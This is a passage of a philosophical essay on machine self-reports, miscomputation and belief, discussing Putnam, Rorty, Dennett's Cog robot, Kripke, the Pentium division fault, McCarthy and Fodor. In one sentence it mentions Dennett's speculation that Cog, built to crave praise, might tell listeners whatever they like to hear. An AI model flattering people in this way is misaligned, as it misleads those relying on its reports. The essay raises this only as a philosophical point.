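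In *The Myth of Jones and the Mirror of Nature*, Jay Garfield accuses Rorty and his followers of a different confusion, between sincerely asserting something and making an introspective judgement. A woman who says "the shop is shut" expresses a belief, but she is talking about the shop and need not have examined her own mind. Similarly, a machine that prints "9 is prime" has printed nothing about itself. The question of whether its self-reports have any authority arises only if it also prints sentences about its own states, as T does.

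### A table that names the wrong state

A programming error can also make T misreport its state, even without a slip or a miscomputation. If the programmer typed "B" instead of "A", T might print "I am in state B" whenever it is in A. It is hard to say whether T is then wrong about itself or "B" is just T's word for A.

If T prints only this sentence, and nothing else in the machine depends on it, we can adopt the second reading without changing our account of the rest of the machine. *Burro* means "butter" in Italian and "donkey" in Spanish, and neither use is a mistake. An operator who reads T's printout as English will be misled, but that doesn't mean T is mistaken.

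Now suppose that the error runs through the whole table. T also has a stored list of which state follows which, and it uses the list to forecast its next state:

| T is in | T prints | T's forecast | T's next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "I am in state B" | "C comes next" | B |
| B | "I am in state C" | "A comes next" | C |
| C | "I am in state A" | "B comes next" | A |

Read as English, every report and forecast in this table is false. But if we take "B" to be T's word for A, "C" its word for B and "A" its word for C, they are all true. T's sentences are consistent with one another on either reading, so studying them will not show whether T is always wrong or just has an unusual vocabulary.

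Suppose T's reports also affect what it does. T has a lamp that lights only in state C, and its list includes the correct rule "the lamp lights in state C". T also controls a camera, and opens the shutter whenever its latest report and the list together imply that the lamp is lit. In state B, T prints "I am in state C", opens the shutter and takes a photograph with the lamp off. A step later, T enters state C and the lamp comes on, but T prints "I am in state A" and the shutter stays closed.

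Interpreting T as using an unusual vocabulary no longer makes everything it says true. If "C" is T's word for B, T is right about its state but wrong about which state lights the lamp. Either way, T is wrong about something, and the black photographs are evidence of this however we translate its words.

Suppose instead that the engineers wire the shutter directly to state C. The camera then works perfectly while the printer keeps producing the same false sentences. Those sentences now have no effect beyond the printout, so there is no longer any reason to say that T has made a mistake about its state.

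People sometimes use the wrong word for a sensation too. A small child who touches a nettle may say "it tickles" while crying and pulling her hand away. An adult will teach her to say "stings" instead, without correcting her belief about what she feels. Defenders of incorrigibility can allow for such cases because, as Tortoreto stresses, their thesis is about what a person believes and not about particular utterances.

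T can have this defence only if it has beliefs in addition to its printed sentences. When T was just a table with a faulty row and a printer, nothing in it could have been right while the sentence was wrong. In the version with the shutter wired to state C, the way the machine handles the lamp might count as a belief. Whether it does depends on what a belief is, and Rorty's definition does not help, because its first condition presupposes that S believes something.

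In practice, programmers would blame the table. One of them wrote it, and can say what the row for A should have contained.

### Must people believe a conscious robot?

The English philosopher J. R. Lucas claimed in 1994 that anyone who accepts a robot as truly conscious must also be ready to take its word about what goes on inside it. This demand seems hard for any machine to meet, because its makers can open it up and check. Dennett (1994), in *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, replied that people might well end up taking the word of Cog, a robot then under construction at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about its own inner workings.

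Cog was to have a head, arms and a torso of about adult size, bolted to a stand at the hips. Its control system consisted of 64 processors, each roughly equal to a desktop computer of the time. The researchers could watch and record the image from each camera and the activity of every processor. Dennett compared this to having electrodes permanently implanted in every neuron. Cog would therefore seem unlikely to be an authority on itself.

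Dennett thought otherwise, for two reasons. First, he expected the recordings to be almost as hard to interpret, at first, as brain scans are. Second, Cog would learn from experience through a long artificial infancy and redesign itself as much as possible, so its makers would probably lose what he called the "hegemony of the artificer", the authority that comes from having made a thing and so knowing what it is supposed to do. He predicted that if Cog ever became able to hold a robust conversation, its own statements would rival the monitors as a source of knowledge about what it was doing and feeling. The published version of Dennett's paper lists among the project's aims that Cog should tell its designers things about itself that they could hardly find out by examining it.

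If Dennett was right about the designers, the verdict on the faulty table would not apply to Cog. We could call T's row for A a mistake because a programmer knew what it should have contained. If Cog had produced the row itself while learning, there would be no programmer's intention to compare it with.

Dennett's answer still does not make Cog's statements incorrigible, because people would weigh them against the monitors and sometimes believe the monitors instead. If the monitors are hard to read, Cog's statements are harder to check but no more reliable. Dennett also suggested that the team might try to make Cog crave human praise and company, which could lead it to say whatever its listeners liked to hear.

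In "The Case for Rorts" (2000), Dennett came closer to Rorty and named incorrigible reports "rorts" after him. Schwitzgebel explains that, for Dennett, any system able to describe itself in a natural language may be wrong about its own consciousness, but there may be no way to correct it.

### The novelist and the witness

Dennett had offered another model of this authority in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). He proposed that researchers begin by treating people's descriptions of their experience as readers treat fiction. Nobody asks how Arthur Conan Doyle found out the colour of Sherlock Holmes's easy chair, or suspects that he got it wrong. Readers correct misprints and otherwise accept what he wrote.

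The comparison has much in common with Putnam's account of T. A misprint resembles a verbal slip, and asking how Doyle knew about the chair is as odd as asking how T ascertains that it is in state A. But Doyle cannot be wrong about the chair, because there is no chair, whereas T's report can be false because T really is in some state when it prints it.

Schwitzgebel makes a similar objection on behalf of people. Someone who describes her experience is making a claim about a real part of the world, which she hopes is true, rather than inventing a story. Dennett himself wrote in the same book that consciousness is "gappy and sparse" and lacks half of what people think is there. People could not be wrong about this if their descriptions were fiction. Schwitzgebel compares them to witnesses in court. A witness may choose her own words, and the court should take her testimony seriously, but its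 truth depends on what happened.

He also argues against incorrigible reports with the example of a traveller who is the only person ever to have visited the Isle of Noo-Na. She describes in some detail a flower she saw there. Experts know that very similar flowers grow on nearby islands, and that these flowers all differ from her description in one feature. They have theoretical reasons to think that this feature hardly varies between species, and they can explain how an amateur might misperceive it. The experts may reasonably correct her although none of them has seen the flower, so being the only witness is not enough to make a report incorrigible.

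If Schwitzgebel is right, the custom that Rorty described has already begun to weaken. Many people say that they see the whole scene in fine detail, out to the edges. Schwitzgebel thinks that the evidence about vision in *Consciousness Explained* shows that they are wrong. Rorty could reply that their claim is a general opinion about what seeing is like, unlike a report such as "my tooth hurts now." This reply defends the simplest reports of sensations, but it leaves many other things people say about their experience undefended.

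Dennett answered in 2007 that people have authority only over the metaphors in which they describe their experience. Schwitzgebel (2024) recalls in *Flexible Pluralism about Others' Interpretation of Your Philosophical Work* that he found this far too weak, since he could choose to call the sun an all-penetrating eye without revealing anything about his knowledge of the sun. At a conference in 2007, he suggested to Dennett that Dennett was using "seems" in two senses, one referring to a person's judgement about her experience, on which her authority is almost unchallengeable, and the other to the experience behind the judgement, on which she has no special authority. Dennett welcomed this interpretation, although Schwitzgebel later met other junior scholars who felt that Dennett had approved quite different ones.

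The same distinction applies to T in the version that photographs the dark. In state B, its stored label is "C", and this label opens the shutter. The printout "I am in state C" matches the label but not the actual state. If the engineers changed the wording to "I take myself to be in state C", only a fault between the store and the paper could make it false, which is close to what Putnam and Dennett had said about verbal errors. Even this report would not be incorrigible in Rorty's sense, because an engineer could read the store and find a different label.

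## What settles which program a machine is running?

When the prime-number machine dropped the word "not", we could call this a machine error because we knew that its program required the word. Suppose an engineer finds the machine with no manual and no trace of its makers. She can test every relay and watch it print "9 is prime", but it isn't obvious that she can tell from anything she finds whether it has broken down or is working as it should. She needs to know which program it is running, and several philosophers have doubted that facts about the machine alone settle this.

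### Programs for a stone

Rorty's 1972 paper, which denied that machine reports could match the authority of first-person reports, also argued that logical states are too easy to ascribe to explain anything. In *Mind, Language, and Metaphilosophy*, their edition of his early papers, Leach and Tartaglia quote his claim that anything at all has a logical state for every different program "you have the patience to write". Turing's wheel, for example, could be running a program for traffic lights, with q1 as red, q2 as green and q3 as amber. It could also be running a much longer program, with a separate state for every position of every gear tooth. Rorty thought we could in principle describe a machine at any level of abstraction, and that we pick the level that suits the psychological words we already use about it.

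Often the different programs don't conflict. The traffic-light program and the gear-tooth program are both true of the wheel, and a jammed tooth is a fault under both. Rorty's point threatens the idea of a machine error only if one machine can run conflicting programs, so that the same event is a breakdown under one and correct under the other. Putnam later gave an argument that seems to show this is possible.

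By 1988 Putnam had turned against functionalism. In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*, he argued that every open physical system realises every finite automaton that has no inputs. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a table of moves between them. An open physical system is one that outside influences can reach, such as a stone lying in the sun. Bishop, in *Dancing with Pixies*, explains that the argument relies on such a system being in a different total physical state at every moment. We can call the stone's states at six successive moments s1 to s6 and set them beside two programs, the one for Putnam's machine T and one for a blinking lamp:

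| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 |
| T | A | B | C | A | B | C |
| Blinking lamp | on | off | on | off | on | off |

Let "A" mean "s1 or s4", "B" mean "s2 or s5", and "C" mean "s3 or s6". The stone then goes through T's states in the right order. The physical process that takes the stone from s1 to s2 also takes it from A to B, so the match is not just a coincidence of timing. If we let "on" mean "s1, s3 or s5" and "off" mean the rest, the same stone runs the program for the lamp.

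We could use this method to excuse any breakdown. Suppose a fault once sends T from B back to A, so that it goes through A, B, A, B, C, A. Its total physical state, down to the dust on its relays, differs at each of the six moments. We can therefore label the first and fourth moments A, the second and fifth B, and the third and sixth C, and conclude that T has followed its table.

T's printer is an obstacle to this, because T prints "I am in state A" at the third moment, when the new labels put it in state C. To handle inputs and outputs, Putnam restricted his claim, arguing that any open system with the right inputs and outputs realises every automaton that has them, whatever happens between input and output. Bishop points out that functionalism would then imply behaviourism, the view that mental states are just patterns of behaviour.

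This would also remove the difference between the prime-number machine with the stuck relay and the one with the bad printer, because both answered "9 is prime" and we could label whatever happened between question and answer however we liked.

### What the machine would have done

The philosopher David Chalmers replied that a table covers not only one run but also what the machine would have done from other states and with other inputs. Turing's wheel, starting at q1 with the lever off for six seconds, goes through one sequence of positions. But the lever could have been on or off in each of those seconds, so there are 64 (2^6) possible sequences of lever settings, and the table covers all of them. The labels on the stone cover only one run, and nothing in the stone corresponds to a lever.

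Chalmers therefore required that if a system were in any state in the table and received any input, it would move to the state the table specifies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* calls this the causal account, as opposed to the simple mapping account, which requires only labels that fit.

Chalmers conceded that his requirement does not help with machines that have no inputs, because a clock and a dial can satisfy it for any of them. The clock supplies a reliable succession of physical states. Each dial setting starts a new succession, which we can use to represent any states that the automaton did not visit on its actual run. This did not trouble Chalmers, because an automaton without inputs can only follow a fixed line of states and then loop. He called this "a completely uninteresting kind of structure" and thought that a theory of mind should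 not use such machines.

To deal with Putnam's claim about inputs and outputs, Chalmers also divided a machine's state into parts, such as the locations in its memory, and required a separate part of the physical system for each. This restores the difference between the two prime-number machines. An engineer can find the part that records whether 9 is prime, switch it from "prime" to "not prime", and see the machine's total for the odd primes below 10 fall from 24 to 15, an effect she cannot produce by relabelling the machine.

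Bishop is not satisfied, because he is attacking the claim that running the right program makes a machine conscious. Once we know the input to a robot's program, the program too goes through a single sequence of states, and a stone can match that sequence for as long as the run lasts. He concludes that if running the program were enough for consciousness, there would be consciousness in every stone. But which program a machine is running can depend on what it would do with other inputs, even if it may seem strange for its consciousness to depend on that. A correct test for primes and a careless one that divides only by 2 both print "7 is prime", but they are different programs because only the careless one would print "9 is prime".

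More recently, Anderson and Piccinini (2024) proposed that a machine computes only if the match between its physical states and its computational states is robust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, robustness partly means that the match must survive small disturbances. A light breeze would put the stone into a total state that is not on our list, but T stays in state A if a voltage rises slightly.

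These replies are good reasons to deny that a stone runs T's program, but they do less to explain what a breakdown is. If a tooth on Turing's wheel jams permanently, the wheel will stay at q2 whatever anyone does with the lever. By Chalmers's requirement, it then implements a simpler table instead of Turing's, and it makes no errors in following that table. To say that the wheel has broken, we need a reason to judge it by Turing's table.

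### Kripke on breakdowns

The American philosopher Saul Kripke argued that no physical fact about a machine can supply this reason. He published the argument only as a long footnote in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) and developed it in lectures two years later. Burgess's *Kripke on Functionalism* (2016) reconstructs it from a transcript of one of the lectures.

No physical machine gives the right product for every pair of numbers, because its memory is limited and its parts wear out, so that can't be what makes a machine a multiplier. Burgess invents an operation called "nultiplication", which gives the ordinary product for numbers below some enormous N and 0 otherwise. If N is greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe, nobody will ever see a machine give an answer that distinguishes nultiplication from multiplication.

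A machine has gone wrong only if it fails to do what it is supposed to do. A machine that is supposed to nultiply does nothing wrong when it answers 0. We therefore can't identify a multiplier as a machine that would give the right product if nothing went wrong unless we already know which operation the machine is supposed to perform.

In Burgess's view, Kripke's most important point is that "this machine is malfunctioning" does not state a physical fact about the machine, although "this machine is malfunctioning, considered as an implementation of program P" may well state one. We seldom notice the omission because people design computers and intend them to run particular programs. Brains have no human designers, and Kripke's objection to functionalism was that, without a designer's intentions, nothing determines which program a brain is supposed to be running.

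The problem also arises with much smaller numbers. *Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser, 2012) explains the argument using Kripke's "quaddition", which is the same as addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. One of Feser's readers gave the example of a pocket calculator that displays "Error" for totals above about 10⁹⁹. We could call it an adding machine that fails with large totals, or a machine that correctly performs a slightly different operation.

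Other readers answered that an engineer could open the case and look. One of them, a former programmer, thought that if we found a calculator on an alien planet, we could tell from its circuits whether it added or quadded. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we have only the machine's past answers to go on. A quadding machine must detect numbers of 57 or more, and an engineer can look for the part that does so. She can also use the circuits to predict the machine's answer to a sum that nobody has entered.

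But the circuits do not show how to read the machine's signals. Consider a logic gate, a small circuit that combines two signals into one:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| low voltage | low voltage | low voltage |
| low voltage | high voltage | low voltage |
| high voltage | low voltage | low voltage |
| high voltage | high voltage | high voltage |

Some logic gates output a high voltage only when both inputs are high. If a high voltage stands for 1, such a gate is an AND gate, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If a low voltage stands for 1, the same gate is an OR gate, whose output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, leaves open which of the two it is. He identifies what a machine computes by the differences between voltages that affect its behaviour, and treats the labels 1 and 0 as partly a convention.

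We also could not tell from a complete physical description of the calculator which of its behaviors are malfunctions and which are part of its design. We could only predict the behaviors themselves, such as that it displays "Error" above a certain total, that one transistor sticks in hot weather, and that the screen goes blank under water.

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, defended the usual account of physical computing against Kripke and argued that it need not be circular. To avoid the circle, we could list the calculator's normal working conditions in purely physical terms, for example that it is dry, that the battery supplies 3 volts, and that no transistor is stuck. We could then say that the calculator computes whatever function its answers would follow if these conditions lasted. The list doesn't mention addition, so it doesn't assume which function the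 calculator computes. Kripke could still fairly ask why we should treat dryness as normal and not dampness, but that depends on which conditions the calculator's makers and users care about, and they can usually tell us.

Kripke's argument may also undermine the contrast between machines and people, because his book raises the same doubt about what a person means by "plus". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022, revised November 2026) describes the result as a challenge to the idea that there are any facts about what words mean or what thoughts are about. If that challenge succeeded, no fact would settle what a woman doing a sum in her head meant by "plus", just as none would settle which program the calculator was running.

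### Functions and specifications

Burgess traces part of the trouble to the word "function", which can mean what a thing does or what it is for. An artificial heart is for pumping blood because its inventor intended it to do that. A natural heart also pumps blood, but Burgess denies that an organ produced by natural selection is, strictly speaking, for anything.

According to Dewhurst's *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (2020), Gualtiero Piccinini holds that a computer is a mechanism whose function, in the sense of purpose, is to transform strings of digits according to a rule. A digit is any state that the mechanism's parts can detect and transform, whatever its material. On this account, stones and solar systems do not compute, because they have no such function. In his 2004 paper, Piccinini had already urged philosophers to stop assuming that everything can be described as performing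 computations.

On this account, the jammed wheel is malfunctioning, as expected, because its function is to click round when the lever is off. Designers and users can both give a machine its function, but Tucker points out that, for Piccinini, a machine can have the function of computing something only if properly working machines of its kind can compute it. Intending a stone to calculate therefore doesn't make it a broken computer.

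Tucker thinks that Piccinini has still not explained what a faulty machine is computing. A machine with a flat battery does not compute anything, so it cannot compute wrongly. To miscompute, a machine must compute something that it should not. Tucker therefore distinguishes between a machine's actual function, which depends only on its internal structure, and its proper function, which is what it ought to compute. The machine miscomputes when its actual function does not match its proper function. Tucker admits that he may then have to accept that a solar system computes something, because its parts also interact in regular ways.

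Raymond Turner, a philosopher of computer science, explains where the "ought" comes from. He holds that a description of a machine becomes a specification when it has "correctness jurisdiction" over the machine. If the engineer with the machine from the ditch writes out a table of its behaviour and the machine then does something else, she will correct the table, because it was only a model. A manufacturer who uses the same table as a specification will correct the machine instead.

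Specifications can change too. Manufacturers revise them when they prove too expensive or physically impossible to meet, or fail to express what the customer wanted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buda and Primiero (2024) argue that users, sellers and lawmakers help determine what counts as correct, and that people sometimes base new specifications on earlier mistakes in design or use. A fault can therefore become a feature without any change in the machine.

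### Can software malfunction?

A program can act as a specification for a machine, and it usually has a specification of its own, from which it departs if it contains a bug. Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, extend this idea to every stage of making and running a computer system. Their classification looks like this when we apply it to the prime-number machine, leaving out the stage at which another program translates the source code for the machine:

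| Stage | What it contains | Example of an error | Their term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | what the customer wants | she wants only true answers, and also wants 9 to count as prime | mistake |
| Specification | the exact requirements | they leave out numbers above 1,000, which she needed | failure |
| Algorithm | the method of solution | it tests division by 2 only | failure |
| Source code | the method in a programming language | a bracket is missing | slip |
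| Execution | the working hardware | a relay sticks | operational malfunction |

A mistake is an inconsistency, and a failure is a mismatch with the requirements. A slip here is an error in writing the code, unlike Putnam's verbal slips, which happen in the printer. Only operational malfunctions require a physical fault. All the others would therefore be programming errors in a broad sense, although the programmer is hardly to blame when the error comes from a customer's confusion.

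Fresco and Primiero later joined Luciano Floridi to ask whether software itself can malfunction. They distinguish two ways ordinary products go wrong. A car's starter motor with missing teeth is dysfunctional, because it starts the car less reliably than other motors of its type. A camera that takes good pictures but burns the photographer's hand "misfunctions", because it has a harmful side effect that cameras can avoid.

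Floridi and colleagues argue that a copy of a program cannot be dysfunctional, since it contains the same instructions as every other copy. If one copy performs worse than the rest, the fault lies in the disc or the computer. Suppose a programmer means to write "x * y", which multiplies two numbers, but writes "x + y". Given 3 and 5, every copy of the program will answer 8 instead of 15. Floridi and colleagues would judge each copy by whether it adds, which it does perfectly, and they treat the wrong answer as the programmer's error.

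They allow that a type of software can misfunction, but only if it has a side effect that other software for the same purpose lacks. In 2008, an update to the online game *EVE Online* used a file with the same name as one the operating system needed to start up, and several thousand computers then failed to start. Every copy of the update had the same defect, so a faulty copy could not be compared with a healthy one.

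These conclusions depend on judging a copy by the code the programmer wrote. A customer who paid for a multiplication program will judge her copy by what she ordered and say it doesn't work. Floridi and colleagues can accept this, because they hold that whether something malfunctions depends on the level at which we describe it.

Dewhurst extends their reasoning to hardware and concludes that there is no such thing as miscomputation. He imagines an AND gate that becomes too sensitive to voltage and starts behaving as an OR gate. The component is damaged, but Dewhurst thinks it still computes correctly, because it follows the rule that its new physical structure embodies. A machine that catches fire has stopped computing. He also considers five standards that Piccinini proposed for judging a computer: the designer's intentions, the blueprint, the machine as built, the program and the instructions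 for use. Dewhurst thinks a departure from any of them is either a person's error or a hardware fault, never an error in the computation.

If a gate's rule is whatever its structure makes it do, the gate can never break its rule, and saying that it computes correctly tells us very little. Wittgenstein's man who puts his hand on his head to show how tall he is can't be wrong either, for the same reason. Tucker's terms seem better here because they let us say that the gate now computes OR and ought to compute AND. Dewhurst accepts that people usually mean this kind of mismatch by "miscomputation", so much of the dispute is about the word. Putnam's contrast with verbal slips depends only on the difference between a fault that changes the stored result and one that changes only the printout, and Dewhurst has given no reason to deny that difference.

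### The Pentium division fault

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed that a computer with Intel's new Pentium processor was giving slightly wrong answers in his work on prime numbers. He traced the errors to the way the chip divided. Other users soon found examples that anyone could check:

| Calculation | Correct answer | Answer from a faulty Pentium |
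|---|---|---|
| 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 | 1.33382045 | 1.33373907 |
| 4,195,835 − (4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727) × 3,145,727 | 0 | 256 |

The Pentium did long division in base 4. At each step it used the leading digits of the divisor and of the remainder so far to look up the next digit of the answer, which could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, in a table built into the chip. It then subtracted that digit times the divisor from the remainder. Negative digits allow later steps to compensate for a choice that is slightly too high. The table should have had 1,066 entries, but five were missing. In those five places the chip found a 0 instead of a 2, so it subtracted nothing. This left a remainder too large for the later digits to make up, so the final answer was too small.

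According to Intel, its engineers had worked out the table correctly, but a faulty script left out the five entries when transferring it to the chip's design. The factories then made the chips exactly as designed. No part had worn out or stuck. Intel estimated that about one in nine billion divisions of random numbers would give a wrong result.

The faulty Pentium was therefore a real counterpart of Kripke's quadding machine. We could define "pentivision" as giving the same result as division except where the calculation needs one of the five missing entries. Every faulty Pentium pentivided correctly. Unlike nultiplication, pentivision differs from the ordinary operation in cases that people met in practice, and an engineer could find the cause by examining the chip. Her examination would show that the chip pentivided, but to call this a fault, she would also need to know that Intel had sold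 it as a chip that divides.

Different standards give different verdicts on the same chip:

| Standard | Did the chip depart from it? |
|---|---|
| The rules of division, which users relied on | yes |
| The table as Intel's engineers worked it out | yes |
| The design that Intel sent to its factories | no |
| Other chips from the same design | no |

The Pentium also complicates the test of running the same program on a second machine to tell machine errors from programming errors. Nicely's wrong answers would have recurred on a second faulty Pentium, which suggests a programming error, but disappeared on a computer with Intel's previous processor, which suggests a machine error. His program was correct, so from his point of view the machine was at fault. For the chip's designers, the fault was an error in the instructions for making the machine, much like a wrong line in a program.

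*The nature of computational error*, a message to a mailing list for historians of computing, contrasts the Pentium fault with the Y2K bug, in which programs that stored years as two digits could confuse 2000 with 1900. It calls the Pentium fault an actual flaw "hardwired at the deepest levels" of a system, but describes the Y2K programs as running in an entirely self-consistent way, with results that people did not want. The same is true of the Pentium, which looked up its table correctly every time. The two cases differ in where the unwanted instruction was and how hard it was to change. Programmers could rewrite the date code, but correcting the Pentium's table meant replacing the chip.

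### How much depends on us

In *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, Schweizer defends the simple mapping account and accepts its consequences. He holds that no physical system runs a program in itself, and that saying that one does is a "purely observer-dependent act of ascription". On this view, the difference between a machine error and a programming error would be conventional, since we could always choose a program that the machine had followed.

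The Pentium case suggests that we have less choice than this. We can decide by convention whether a high voltage stands for 1 or 0, and we can call pentivision the chip's proper task. But no such decision would have made a faulty Pentium answer 0 instead of 256, or made a stone divide. Once we have settled on a specification and on how to read the machine's signals, whether the machine departs from the specification is an objective matter, and people who disagree can check by running the division.

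Which specification we should use depends on a purpose, as Kripke argued. For manufactured machines, there are usually facts about that purpose in contracts, manuals and the designers' intentions, and one party can be wrong about them. Intel's customers had bought the Pentium chip to divide, and Intel could not plausibly have told them that it was meant to give the wrong quotients it sometimes gave. Intel at first offered new chips only to customers who could show that they needed accurate division, but after weeks of protest it offered one to anybody who asked and set aside 475 million dollars for the cost.

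The engineer with the machine from the ditch can therefore learn a lot about it without knowing its purpose. She can work out the table it now follows and find out whether a fault affects the store or only the printer. If she sees a freshly broken tooth, she can make a good guess at how the machine used to behave. She cannot tell from the relays alone whether it was supposed to behave that way. Nor can she tell that a switch setting means "9 is prime" unless she knows how its makers read the store or finds some reason in the machine's workings to read it that way.

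## What would make an inner state a belief and not just the cause of an utterance?

Suppose the engineer learns from a manual that one of her machine's switch settings stands for "9 is prime". She can now read the machine's store, but she still does not know whether the machine believes that 9 is prime or just contains a switch that makes the printer type those words. Philosophers and computer scientists have given at least five accounts of the difference.

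These accounts disagree about whether a machine can believe something it never says, say something it does not believe, or have a false belief when no part of it is broken. None of these was possible for state A of Putnam's machine T, because T, when working properly, printed "I am in state A" exactly when it was in that state. A state tied so closely to one sentence looks more like the cause of an utterance than like a belief.

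### Beliefs as useful descriptions

The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that an ordinary thermostat has three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or about right. His thermostat turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise leaves it alone. On his account, its only goal is for the room to be about right, and it has no beliefs about anything else, even whether the heating is on. It also doesn't understand the concept of being too cold, because the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

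McCarthy admitted that this was partly a provocation, because we can understand a thermostat perfectly well without mentioning beliefs. He thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription "expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person", and useful when it helps us to predict, repair or improve the machine. When the upstairs of his own house became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken, because a controller had tried to shut off the hot water but a valve had stuck. Talking about beliefs helped him distinguish a fault in what the system had registered from a fault in carrying out its instructions, much as Putnam distinguished a miscomputation from a verbal slip.

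To say when such talk is justified in general, McCarthy wrote B(s, p) for "the machine believes the sentence p when it is in state s". For one thermostat, B is just a list that pairs three states with three sentences. He thought it impossible to define a single B for every machine in every environment, so he gave conditions for judging any B that somebody might propose. Among other things, the beliefs that B ascribes should:

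- include the more obvious consequences of one another;
- change in reasonable ways, through inference, observation or messages from outside;
- be as consistent as possible;
- lead to fairly rational action, given the machine's goals;
- include whatever the machine asserts, unless it has a goal that involves lying;
- be no more numerous than its behaviour and internal changes require.

The last condition keeps us from ascribing beliefs to a stone, because beliefs wouldn't help explain anything a stone does. If several versions of B are reasonably good, the machine believes only what counts as a belief under all of them.

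These conditions allow McCarthy to answer yes to all three questions. He wanted to say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after its wires to the furnace are cut, because saying so might help somebody repair it. The condition about lying lets a machine say what it does not believe. A machine can also have a false belief when none of its parts are broken, since a thermostat above a hot lamp will register that the room is too hot even though its thermometer works perfectly.

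Verbal slips are more awkward for McCarthy. The machine with the bad printer was not lying when it typed "9 is prime", so the printout counts in favour of ascribing that belief to it, but the total of 15 that it got for the odd primes below 10 counts against. To give the total more weight, McCarthy must treat the printer as broken. He reasons similarly about the severed wires, saying that we are entitled to distinguish a broken temperature control system from a mere collection of parts. But we can draw that distinction only if we know what the system is supposed to do, so his ascriptions sometimes depend on a specification as well as on the machine.

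### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett also thought that we ascribe beliefs in order to predict behaviour, and he explained what happens to the ascription when something breaks. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three predictive strategies, or stances. In the physical stance, we predict what a chess computer will do from its circuits and the laws of physics. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. In the design stance, we ignore the circuits and assume that the computer will do what its program specifies. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational player that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and we work out what such a player would do.

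The higher stances make prediction easier by assuming more. The design stance works only if no part has failed, and the intentional stance works only if the program is also good. When a circuit burns out, we can't reliably predict the next move from the program or from what a good player would do, so we have to go back to predicting from the physics. Dennett's simpler example is an alarm clock. Anyone can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but not after somebody has filled it with liquid helium.

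According to Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance really is a believer. He excludes a lectern. We could say that it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there, but we can predict that it will stay put without attributing either state to it. He also denies that belief is merely a matter of the observer's interpretation. Martians might predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone, but he argues that they would miss something real if they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

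On this view, a clam that keeps its shell shut can believe there is danger about without saying anything. People can also say what they do not quite believe without lying or making a slip, because language often demands more precision than their beliefs and desires have. Dennett gives the example of a customer who orders baked beans and is asked by the waiter how many. A machine that could print only "prime" or "not prime" would be in a similar position if its store recorded only a slight leaning toward one answer.

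False beliefs require what Dennett calls "a special genealogy", which consists mainly of true beliefs. A man who falsely believes there is a snake on a barstool correctly believes that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. The program that generalised from 3, 5 and 7 has such a history, since everything it had registered about those numbers was true.

Ordinary miscalculation fits less well. Dennett wrote that intentional explanation "cannot be accommodated either to breakdown or to less than optimal design". In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (2011) answers with the example of a boy who gives him the wrong change at a lemonade stand. Stich assumes that the boy is not yet very good at sums, rather than that he is trying to cheat or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents. We can coherently say that the boy has a false belief about the change even though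 nothing in him has broken.

Dennett can reply that we start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downwards as needed. This is sensible, but we need some basis for the revision. To predict that the program with only one divisor will call 9, 15 and 21 prime, we must know which divisor it tests, which is a fact about its design. So a programming error, like a machine error, can require us to return to a lower stance.

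In the worst cases, Dennett thinks there is no fact about what a person or machine believes. He compares them to a partly melted amplifier, for which nobody could draw a wiring diagram. Someone who holds that beliefs are definite inner states will suspect that the belief exists and that Dennett's method has failed to detect it.

### Sentences in the store

Jerry Fodor was the leading defender of definite inner states. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) and later books, he argued that a person who believes something has an inner sentence with that meaning, written in the brain's own code. To be a belief, the sentence must also serve as a premise in reasoning and guide action. The same sentence might be a wish if it had a different role.

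Fodor had already explained why beliefs should not be identified with Putnam's logical states. In *What Psychological States are Not*, Block and Fodor (1972) point out that a machine like T is in only one state of its table at a time, whereas a person has many beliefs at once. A person also keeps a belief while doing and thinking other things. It would be odd to say that a woman is believing something at this moment, as we might say that she is speaking French. Most importantly, a machine table is a finite list, but apart from the limits of memory and lifespan, there is no end to the things a person could believe, such as that 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 2 = 4 and 3 + 3 = 6.

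Block and Fodor also thought that table states are too fine-grained to be mental states. If two people's pains differed only in that one person was more likely to say "damn" and the other "darn", their pains would have to count as different states. They left open that a belief might be a "computational state", meaning any state that we can describe in terms of a machine's inputs, outputs and table states. A sentence in the machine's store is a good candidate, because a machine can hold many sentences at once, keep them while it does other work, and build an unlimited variety of them from a few symbols.

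On Fodor's view, the three questions have clear answers. A machine can store a sentence without ever printing it. It can also print a sentence that it has not stored, or has not stored as a belief. And even a machine in perfect condition can store a false sentence, because somebody misinformed it or because it drew a reasonable but false conclusion.

Dennett thought that requiring a belief to be stored as a sentence ruled out some genuine beliefs. He reported that the designer of one chess program said a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. This description was useful and accurate, although no such sentence appeared anywhere in the rival program. Fodor replied that his theory requires a machine to store the information it reasons about, but not the rules it follows. McCarthy similarly distinguished programs that use a law of logic from programs that believe it. He held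 that a program would need a language for talking about sentences to believe such a law.

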